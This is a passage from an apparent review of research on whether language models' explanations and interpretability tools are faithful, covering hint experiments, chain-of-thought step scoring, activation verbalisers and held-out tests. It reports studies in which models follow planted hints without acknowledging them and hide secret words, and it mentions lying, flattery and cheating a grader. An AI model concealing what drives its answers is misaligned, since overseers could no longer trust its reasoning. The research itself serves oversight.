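- *Random directions of equal size* show how much any push of that strength disturbs the model. They are too easy to beat if the researcher trained the tested direction to change the output, since training can find an effective direction even in a layer with random weights. A fairer rival is a direction trained with the same effort at a random place in the model, as in Wang and Veitch's second comparison.

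- *Separate tests of a direction's parts* show whether its effect depends on a part that can't reach the output. In GPT-2's MLP layer, removing this part cut the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. As Wu and colleagues point out, a real representation may also have a disconnected part, so a fall in the effect is a reason for suspicion and not proof.

- *Patching the full component* brings in the whole activation from a real run, so it can't create an abnormal mixture within that component. In the tiny network, it would copy all of (5, 0, 5). If one direction has a large effect and the full component has none, the direction may be working through a dormant route. However, the component could also contain two real signals that cancel out.

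- *Checks on other behaviour* show whether an edit changes only what it should. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found SAE features that each seemed to represent a single concept, such as tense or sentiment. Steering with one of them usually changed several concepts. A researcher who measured only the intended concept would have missed this.

- *Checks for abnormal activations* ask whether the model ever produces the edited values by itself. In the tiny network, (3, 2, 1) fails at once, because h₂ is always 0 on real inputs.

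Unusual activations are harder to judge in large models. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that an unusual activation can be harmless, for instance when the unusual part has no effect on later layers. Such an activation is a problem when it switches on a pathway that is normally inactive.

Liu and Chen tested whether distance from normal activations could identify the interventions that succeeded only because of a planted pathway. Two common distance measures, taken at the edited location, did worse than chance on the "he" or "she" task (AUROC 0.21 to 0.46), and their AUROC never exceeded 0.62 on any task. The misleading interventions were, if anything, closer to normal activations than the others.

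Checking later layers worked better. Liu and Chen repeated each intervention while forcing the neurons in later layers to stay within their range in ordinary runs that give the same answer. If this shrank the intervention's effect, the effect had depended on abnormal activity. The test identified the misleading successes with an AUROC of 0.82–1.00 when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range, the AUROC fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. A refined test that also checked for abnormal combinations of neuron activity raised the AUROC to 0.73–0.85 in the Pythia models, but did no better than chance for Qwen2.5-7B on the "he" or "she" task.

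## Experiments on the reasons models state

Researchers can also edit the reasoning that a model writes out, which is simpler than editing activations because only the words change. These experiments test whether the reasoning text helps the model compute its answer and, separately, whether the text describes what drove that answer.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) uses the Catalan numbers to show that a computation can depend on a text that does not explain it. Each Catalan number depends on all the earlier ones, so a program can write down 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 and use them to calculate 42. The program needs this list, but the list does not give the formula. Another program could add 10 to each number when it writes and subtract 10 when it reads. Its list, 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, would work just as well but would mislead anyone who took it literally. A language model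 similarly computes each new token from the text so far and carries nothing else over, so it may need a passage that leaves out, or even misdescribes, how it reached its answer.

### Planting a cue

The hint experiment tests whether a model reports a cause that researchers have planted. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
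3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its explanation acknowledges the hint.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that planted cues could change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, also frequently used cues without mentioning them. An explanation that omits such a cue is incomplete, though it may still help people predict what the model will do.

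*Lie to Me* (2026) applied the four steps to 12 models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The model switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint (29%). Not every switch is due to the hint, however, and a model that switched by chance has no influence from the hint to report. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and that removing a comma can change its answer.

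Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, allow for this by subtracting a baseline:

concealed following above baseline = share of questions on which the model follows the hint without acknowledging it − share on which it picks the same option with no hint

Suppose a model follows the hint on 40% of questions and acknowledges it in half of those cases, or 20% of all questions. If it picks the same option on 5% of questions without a hint, the result is 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points.

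Dhoot and colleagues tested eleven models, each on 60 science questions that it could answer correctly at least half the time. A simple hint placed a wrong answer in a metadata tag next to the question. Every model followed these hints more often than its baseline. The rate of following a hint without acknowledging it ranged from 3 points above baseline for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 points above for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3 Flash followed the most hints but acknowledged them at an average rate, while GPT-5.5 concealed the largest share but followed only a moderate number.

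The results were different for hints that require a calculation, which Scott Emmons and colleagues had introduced in 2025 to test Google's Gemini models. A hint might give the answer as (X + D) mod 4, with A = 0, B = 1 and so on. If X is 23 and D is 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hinted answer is C. A model that has to write out the calculation can't follow the hint secretly. Dhoot and colleagues found that the rate at which models secretly followed hints fell close to the baseline for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but almost always showed the calculation.

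So when a model has to write out a calculation to complete it, the text also tends to reveal what caused the answer. But the result may also arise because having to spell out where a planted answer came from makes a model less likely to use it. The experiment can't distinguish this effect from an inability to calculate without writing. Models also tended to write out the calculation even when they didn't need to. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training made this a habit, in which case different training could remove it.

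The figures also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. For simple hints, a second model judged whether the reasoning referred to or relied on the planted answer. In a separate test of OLMo-3, an open model, 76% of the chains of thought that counted as concealing the hint still named the planted metadata. Some discussed a "success rate" that appeared beside the planted answer. Such a chain does not disclose that the model relied on the hint, but it would give an overseer some reason to be suspicious.

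OLMo-3's developers have released versions from several stages of its training, so Dhoot and colleagues could see when concealment arose. After training on example answers, the model followed 19% of hints and concealed this in 43% of those cases. Its reasoning often included the correct calculation, then a note that the metadata disagreed, and then the metadata's answer. After further training on preferences between answers, it followed 15% of hints but concealed this in 57% of those cases. Its reasoning now more often contained a new derivation that led to the planted answer. A developer who tracked only how often the model followed hints would have seen an improvement.

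*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) plants the cue inside the model's own chain of thought. The inserted text tells the model to leave out an expected name, such as Einstein, and gives either a mild reason or an outrageous one, such as hatred of humans. The inserted reasoning changed what the models wrote, but they did not admit it, so their accounts of their reasons were unfaithful.

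### Scoring each step

Hint experiments can expose a missing cause, but they reveal little about the steps that a chain of thought does contain. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measure how much each step contributes with a *True Thinking Score*. They change the numbers in a step by small random amounts, add the words "The final result is" straight after it, and see how likely the model is to give the answer it reached with its full, unedited reasoning. They do this once with the preceding steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score of a step s is

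TTS(s) = ½ (|E_intact| + |E_changed|)

Each E is the probability of that answer with the original step minus its probability with the edited step. E_intact shows whether the model needs the step when everything before it is intact. E_changed shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer when its context is unreliable. Because of the absolute values, a step that pushes the model away from the answer also counts as having an effect.

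Suppose that editing a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.93 when the context is intact, and from 0.50 to 0.10 when it is not. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.21. A test with only the intact context would show almost no effect, because the earlier steps already contained enough to reach the answer.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote scored 0.005 or less. The share was over 30% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps *decorative*. Most were intermediate calculations, but in some the model appeared to check its own work.

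The score does identify steps the model doesn't need. Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains and asked it to answer from the rest. Accuracy stayed largely the same, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. They also trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 shortened chains. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its average reasoning length fell by one third, from 732 tokens to 488, although the paper describes this as a 66% reduction.

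### Why a step without effect may still matter

A low score does not prove that a step is decorative, partly because the score measures only the step's effect on an answer given immediately afterwards. Suppose a model calculates 17 × 3 = 51, adds 9 to get 60, and divides by 4 to get 15. If it has to answer right after the multiplication, it may be unlikely to say 15 whether or not the 51 is correct. The multiplication would then score close to zero, even though the rest of the calculation depends on it.

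Deleting a step also does not settle whether the model needed it. Deleting the multiplication leaves its result in the next line, 51 + 9 = 60. The model can answer from the shortened text, but it might never have written that text without the deleted step. The smaller model that Zhao and colleagues retrained is better evidence because it wrote the shorter reasoning itself. But this only shows which steps a model needs after retraining, and it may have needed more before.

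Chains of thought are also redundant. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied five models on maths problems that the models got wrong at least four times out of five when they had to answer without reasoning, so the reasoning as a whole was necessary. The researchers then edited one step at a time: they deleted it, replaced it with filler, reworded it, or replaced its activations with an average from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, the edit made no meaningful difference to whether the model got the right answer.

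Nikankin and colleagues think the models could recover the answer from other steps, although they did not test this explanation separately. If two steps contain the same result, either one is enough to produce the answer, so both look decorative even though the model needs one of them.

The researchers therefore deleted many steps together. They began with the shortest opening part of each chain that was enough to reach the answer. They then removed steps as long as the remaining text led the model to the right answer at least four times out of five and the model was reasonably likely to write that text in response to the question. The likelihood condition excludes a chain that merely states the answer, since a model would rarely write one straight after a hard problem, even though it would pass the accuracy test.

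The number of steps left over depended on the order in which the researchers tried to remove them:

| How they chose the order | Steps still needed, averages across models and datasets |
|---|---|
| Influence estimated from inside the model | 18–31% |
| Random | 22–33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking after reading the text | 31–43% |

Gemini's ranking did worse than random order in all ten combinations of model and dataset. A step that looks important to a capable reader is evidently not always one the model needs. Probes trained on the models' activations identified the needed steps with an accuracy of about 80% or more, compared with at most 60% for Gemini, though the models may not use the information the probes detect.

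An edit can also change how the model uses its text. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a report from Brown University, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-OSS-20B adds three-digit numbers. To add 435 to 111, the model writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, and so on. The researchers changed the second line to begin 611 + 30. If the model relies on this line, it should continue with 641, but if it has already worked out the sum some other way, it should write 541. Averaged over the steps, the output followed the edit only 39% of the time.

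When Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely after an edit introduced an error into its reasoning, it explicitly corrected the error in 44 of the 60 chains they read. They suspected that the model normally relies on a step but looks elsewhere when the step contains a mistake. If so, less of the reasoning may be there for appearance than the earlier result seems to show.

To test this, they recorded the model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier word, during unedited runs on other sums. They then forced the model to use those patterns in the edited runs. For the second addition, the output followed the edit 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when the model could adjust its attention. Patterns recorded from other edited runs gave 14.7%, so fixing the attention in place does not by itself explain the increase. The simple edit had therefore probably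 made this step look much less important than it normally is.

The effect was weaker at most other steps, and three-digit addition is easy enough that the model may not need to write anything down. Still, Zhao and colleagues also edit numbers, so some of their low scores may be for steps the model normally uses but ignored because they contained an error.

Their own steering experiment suggests that a model's use of a step can vary. They subtracted the average activations for low-scoring steps from those for high-scoring ones and added the resulting direction while the model read a step. When a model had written a correct check of its work but ignored it and answered wrongly, steering at the best layer made it use the check and recover the right answer about half the time. In a related test, random directions sometimes worked nearly as well. For example, the learned direction made Llama-3.1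 disregard an error in a MATH problem 54% of the time, and a random one did so 48% of the time.

### Reports about a model's own state

Models also make statements about their own states, such as "I'm uncertain" or "I'm frustrated". Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, proposes that a faithful report of such a state should stay the same if the surrounding words change but the state does not. He calls this requirement *semantic invariance*.

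In the experiment, four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new demand. With each action, the model rated its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). It could also use a tool described as clearing accumulated strain and returning the model to a neutral state. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In control runs, the model instead had a tool that checked the system's status.

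| Model | Change in rating after the "reset" | Change after the status check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

No model completed the task. The tool's description mattered more than its reply, since ratings fell about as much as before when the soothing description was paired with a neutral reply. Szeider then told the models to ignore soothing language and base their ratings only on whether their submissions succeeded. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after a reset. Claude stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to allow a comparison.

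The models chose when to use the tools, and the description suggested resetting when strain was high. Some of the fall in ratings may therefore have happened anyway, since high ratings tend to drop back. That would not explain why ratings also rose less over the whole session in all four models when the reset tool was available.

Only the state of the task is known to have stayed the same. Szeider compares the tool to a sugar pill. A patient who reports less pain after taking one is reporting honestly, because the expectation of relief can change what the patient feels. The description may likewise have changed something in the model's activations, which the rating then reflected accurately. Or the model may have written what fitted the story, and the experiment can't show which happened. In either case, a lower rating was not evidence that the task was going better, so anyone who used the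 ratings to track progress would have been misled.

### What a transcript leaves open

Suppose a transcript contains a hint that the answer is B, a page of sensible reasoning that never mentions the hint, and a final answer of B. The model may have ignored the hint and worked out the answer, or it may have taken the answer from the hint and written reasoning to match. Both processes can produce exactly the same transcript, so even a careful reader can't tell which one occurred.

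Running the question again without the hint helps show whether the hint affected the answer. If the answer consistently changes, the hint made a difference. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the hint but may still have used it, because the hint and the reasoning could each have been enough. A transcript that mentions the hint does not prove that the hint mattered, because a model can cite an expert's opinion that had no effect on its answer.

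Comparing answers doesn't show how a model produced its explanation. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions claiming that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters then chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, they attributed their answer to the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases.

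The expert's supposed opinion was clearly a cause of many of the answers. But a model computes its explanation separately, after it has answered. It may construct a justification from the answer alone, or it may use the expert's opinion without mentioning it, and both could produce the same text.

Eftekharizadeh therefore examined the models' activations and found a direction that predicted almost perfectly which option the expert had named. He kept the answer fixed, edited the activations along this direction, and measured whether the beginning of the explanation changed. In the model with the largest effect, this edit had more effect than an edit along a random direction in all three repeats, which many researchers would accept as proof that the explanation used the cue. He then scrambled the labels for which option the expert had named and fitted another direction in the same way. This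 direction should have contained no information about the expert's choice, but it reproduced 61–76% of the effect.

A fourth model passed the stricter test on one measure, but this may be because the real and scrambled edits differed in size, so it remains unclear whether the explanations drew on the expert's opinion. The study also examined explanations that small models gave after answering, which may behave differently from a chain of thought written beforehand.

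Similar activations are not enough to show that a model's reasoning and answer share a cause. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the SAE features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after a chain of thought. Ablating the shared features reduced the probability of the answer far more than ablating random ones did, but the amount of overlap hardly predicted the size of this effect. Of the cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median effect, compared with about 50% expected by chance. In a case study, some of the shared features that influenced the answer did not appear in the written reasoning.

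## Tests of whether an explanation predicts behaviour

Suppose a model reads a patient's record, predicts heart disease and explains that the patient's age was the main reason. If the explanation is true, the model should often answer differently for a similar patient who is much younger. An observer can make that prediction from the explanation and check it by running the model on the second patient's record, without knowing how the model produced the explanation. An explanation's *counterfactual simulatability* is the degree to which it helps observers predict the model's answers to other inputs in this way. Yanda Chen and colleagues began measuring it for language models in 2023.

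An observer can often guess the second answer without any explanation, for example by assuming that similar patients get the same answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore ask the observer, itself a language model, to predict twice. Both times it sees the original question, the model's answer and the altered question, but only once does it also see the explanation. *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

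NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, the gain is 0.08 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 27%. The same rise from 0.90 to 0.98 would give an NSG of 80%, because the largest possible gain was only 0.10. If the explanation lowers accuracy from 0.70 to 0.64, the NSG is −20%.

### What self-explanations add

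The result depends heavily on which altered questions the researchers choose. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1 gram. If the altered question compares a pea with a dollar bill, the observer has to guess what weight the model would give a dollar bill, because the explanation did not cover it. Artificial edits can also produce nonsense, such as a medical record that contradicts itself.

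Mayne and colleagues avoided both problems by taking their questions from real datasets and pairing records that differ in at most two features. Their 7,000 pairs cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. The dilemmas needed a different pairing rule. Every question has two possible answers.

The study tested 18 models, with five models as observers. Each model's explanations helped the observers on average, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. GPT-5.2's explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for the user helped more than the chains of thought, perhaps because the chains were more than five times as long.

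NSG varied widely between tasks. It was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made its behaviour harder to predict (−30%). In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It went straight, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men.

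For 5–15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading", but the count includes cases that the observers would have got wrong anyway, so the explanations did not cause all the errors. Some models also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so no explanation could make every prediction correct. But an observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78%, compared with 36% using its explanations.

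Part of the gain may have little to do with the model's reasons. Without explanations, the observers too often predicted that the answer would change. One of them, Qwen3-32B, predicted a different answer in 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and this fell to 20% with the explanation. Any sensible argument for the original answer might have had a similar effect. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. These replacements produced about nine-tenths of the gain.

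An explanation can also help an observer predict a model's behaviour without naming the real cause. For example, a model might judge loan applicants by postcode but cite income in its explanations. If richer applicants live in certain postcodes, an observer who believes the explanations will usually predict the next decision correctly. Comparing applicants with equal incomes but different postcodes would expose the error, but the more closely income and postcode are correlated, the fewer such pairs a real dataset contains.

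### Finding causes in real conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, went looking for causes that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, uses language models to find odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and run experiments on it. It works in four steps:

1. *Sample.* The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
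2. *Screen.* Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time.
3. *Investigate.* An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways. After each edit it collects a new batch of answers, and a separate model counts how many show the behaviour.
4. *Verify.* A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and only well-supported investigations stay in the dataset.

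A user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 answers misstated the range. With the parameters renamed to a and b and nothing else changed, only 1 of 30 answers contained the error.

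Gemma made the mistake 57% of the time when the two parameters were renamed "upper" and "lower", and 20% of the time when they were renamed "range" and "offset". Removing the rest of the script hardly changed the error rate (93%), and even adding a comment that explained what the parameters did only reduced it to 73%. Gemma usually did the arithmetic correctly and then gave a summary that contradicted it, apparently because the parameter names suggested a minimum and a maximum.

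Karvonen and colleagues turn such experiments into claims that an edit changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. They discard claims in between, so chance variation in 30 answers rarely decides the label. Renaming the parameters changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. A claim about removing the rest of the script would be false, because that changed the rate by only about 6 points.

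The false claims are hard to dismiss at a glance because each began as an idea the agent thought worth testing. The agent also writes a general explanation of each behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues do not treat it as the truth and score predictions only against the measured outcomes.

### Tools that read activations

CHIVE's claims make it possible to test whether a tool that reads a model's activations helps to explain its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs, it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

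- An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes activations in prose.
- An SAE lists the most active features, each with its label.

The tools could read activations but not change them, since an intervention would come close to running the experiment that Opus had to predict. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other models in place of Opus. These are the AUROCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B:

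| Reader | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two made Gemini perform much worse. The tools also did not help with claims about Qwen3-8B, whether or not it reasoned before answering. Letting Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings did not help either.

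The autoencoder's descriptions changed Opus's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly towards "this edit has no effect". Accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%. Overall accuracy dropped by about two points, but the same descriptions would have looked helpful on a test made up mostly of false claims.

The descriptions rarely stated the causal link that Opus needed. Among 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement of the link for only three, or 0.6%. Including descriptions of every token in the transcript, not just those Opus had picked, raised the figure to only 1.2%. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the transcript already showed both. Vaguer clues in favour of a link appeared for 47% of the true claims,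 but also for 30% of the false ones. Adding these clues to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUROC by 0.001.

Some descriptions did help. In the randomNum case reported by Karvonen and colleagues, the autoencoder described Gemma as probably generating a random integer "between min and max", which pointed Opus towards the parameter names.

In another case, the descriptions made Opus's prediction worse. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing that default removed the behaviour, so Gemma had copied the name from there. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions at that point were about listing famous streamers. After reading them, Opus lowered its probability that the default mattered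 from 0.56 to 0.32. The descriptions may have been right about what Gemma's activations represented, but they were poor evidence of where the name came from.

Every cause that CHIVE finds is in the prompt, which gives a transcript reader an advantage. The same tools have done well at uncovering behaviours that researchers planted by fine-tuning, where the cause is not in the text. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are also simple mistakes or odd choices, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model may represent more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, more clearly. Some edits may have unpredictable effects, so nobody knows how high a method could score without running the experiments.

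A common defence of these tools is that they suggest explanations a reader would miss, even if they can't confirm them. The appendix to the CHIVE paper tests this on four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an autoencoder to find a cause of a model's behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. Karvonen and colleagues described only the behaviour to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, both trained before the autoencoder paper appeared, and asked each model ten times per case for five possible causes.

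The right cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts for every case. In six of the eight combinations of model and case, it was among them in all ten. This is modest evidence, since there were only four cases and the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one is right. The main experiment tested choosing between plausible causes, and the tools did not help with that.

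### Comparing descriptions with the text

Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders are *activation verbalisers*, models that turn another model's activations into words. A verbaliser can seem to reveal knowledge stored in a model when it is only repeating information from the model's input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*) checked for this on tests that earlier researchers had used to show that verbalisers work. In one test, the verbaliser receives activations from a text about a country and has to name the country's currency.

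A verbaliser trained to answer questions about Llama 3.1 8B's activations got 64% right on average. An ordinary copy of Llama given the text and the question, but no activations, also got 64%. On Ministral 8B, the verbaliser got 61% and the text-only model got 68%. The verbaliser did better on some tasks, such as naming an athlete's sport from Llama's activations (84% against 76%). Li and colleagues also set up cases in which the verbaliser had facts that the model under study lacked. The verbaliser often answered from those facts, so a correct answer does not prove that the model under study had the information.

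Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how much a reader can learn from an autoencoder's descriptions. For each conversation, he produced one short true account and up to eight rivals, each with one or two details changed. A language model then had to pick the true account. As a baseline, he gave it a description from a different conversation, and he measured the gain in the same way as NSG:

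gain = (AUC with the right description − AUC with a wrong one) / (1 − AUC with a wrong one)

AUC here is the share of rivals that rank below the true account. The descriptions gave a gain of 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B, whereas the transcript gave 92–100%. Some gap is unsurprising, because each description covered a single activation near the end of a conversation. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation they came from.

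This pattern may arise because autoencoder training rewards descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation, whether or not they rule out similar false accounts. Denamganaï proved that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the words mean what a reader thinks. If one model consistently wrote "cat" for "dog" and the other learned to undo the swap, they would rebuild the activations just as well but mislead everyone else. But such private codes did not explain the poor results in his experiments.

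In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read an autoencoder's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. The autoencoder had first learned from examples written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so some of the accuracy may come from the autoencoder rather than from Qwen. Opus 4.8 was also much more accurate than Qwen when both read only the text, so whether a tool beats a text-only reader can depend on how good the reader is.

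The same study tested whether descriptions reveal the influence of a hint. Qwen saw 30 questions with a mark next to the right option, followed by one with the mark next to a wrong option. If it then answered wrongly, a judge decided from the description whether the mark had caused the error. Scores on this test improved early in the autoencoder's training, but further training did not raise them. A better design did not raise them either, though it improved most of the other scores.

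Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise, and they cite CHIVE in support. Denamganaï's results make this less likely to be the whole explanation. In both of his models, a linear probe could tell from an activation whether a hint had caused the answer, yet the descriptions never mentioned the hint. The probe shows only a correlation, and the two studies used different models and hints. But at least in Denamganaï's models, the activations contained information about the hint's effect that an autoencoder could have described.

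### Whether models know themselves better than outsiders do

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have *privileged self-knowledge*, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer can't obtain. In all five model families, a model's own explanations gave observers a higher NSG than explanations from other models did, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the other models were stronger.

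Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence that models have private information that helps them predict their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. One copy of each model learned from about 24,000 claims about itself, and another copy learned from the same number of claims about the other model. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same claims.

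The two results can both be true because the outside models were in different positions. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the outside model was explaining its own decision, which happened to match that of the model being predicted. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet's cited a mixture of salary, rank, age and education. When the employee's time at the company and education both increased, all five observers predicted GPT-5.2's new answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from Sonnet's.

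This is good evidence that GPT-5.2's explanation reflected something specific to GPT-5.2. However, an outsider who had studied thousands of its decisions might have noticed the same habit. Karvonen and colleagues let their outside model study decisions in this way, and the advantage disappeared. Their experiment is the stricter test of privileged knowledge, though it covers only two small models and yes-or-no predictions, not written explanations.

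The studies also reach different conclusions about whether self-explanations help. Karvonen and colleagues gave five observer models, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, a model's own account of its odd behaviour. These accounts helped none of the observers. After the researchers trained the models on explanations from CHIVE's investigations, the new accounts helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the accounts confidently named specific edits that often made no difference.

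They suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. A model that judges a patient from eight listed features has only a few possible reasons to report, whereas the cause of an odd answer in a long conversation could be almost anything. For instance, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

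A model that can predict what influences its answers may still not mention those influences when it explains them. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words or a user's opinion into questions and trained two models to predict whether the insertion would change their answer. The correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from near zero to more than 0.66, but the models still struggled to mention the insertions that had changed their answers. Their explanations improved only when further training rewarded them for mentioning an insertion if it had changed the answer and leaving it out otherwise.

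More recent evidence favours privileged knowledge. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives Qwen3.6-27B an "observer" role that uses the same weights as the assistant but answers questions about the assistant's behaviour. On five tests for problems such as flattery, lying and cheating on coding tasks, the observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.684 and 0.647 for two larger outside models trained on the same data.

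That gap probably overstates the value of self-knowledge, because another outside model scored 0.828 by reading the transcripts, with no special training. The two trained outsiders may have been poor judges to begin with, or the training may not have suited them. Karvonen and colleagues guarded against this by having each of their models play both roles, so that neither could score higher just by being the better learner.

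The type of question may also matter. In 2025, Belinda Li and colleagues found an advantage for self-trained models with the same pair that Karvonen and colleagues used, but on planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference. The effect may be fragile, or a model may have to learn its own general habits before any private information can help, and learning them takes far more data for varied behaviour than for hints.

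## Tests on new data, new models and natural behaviour

A probe or an explanation may predict well only on cases that resemble the ones its makers used. The usual precaution is a *held-out test*. Researchers set aside some of their examples, often a random 20%, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on those set aside. This catches a probe that has memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on an accidental pattern in the dataset, because a random split leaves the same pattern in both parts.

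In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to hide a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", with four copies for each of five words. Linear probes identified the hidden word almost perfectly from a copy's activations. But the training and test data contained activations from the same copies, so a probe could succeed by detecting which copy produced the activations, without detecting the word itself. A stricter test would train the probes on three copies for each word and test them on the fourth.

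A stronger test changes something that stayed the same throughout training. What it can reveal depends on the change:

- A new *topic* catches a probe that relies on the vocabulary of one subject.
- A new *format*, such as a long conversation in place of a single question, catches a probe that relies on layout or length.
- A new *version of the model* catches a probe that fits only one set of weights, since further training can change how a model represents a concept.
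- A new *source of the behaviour* catches a probe that depends on how researchers produced it. For example, a model may lie because a prompt tells it to or because it learned to lie in training.

### A deception probe with two readings

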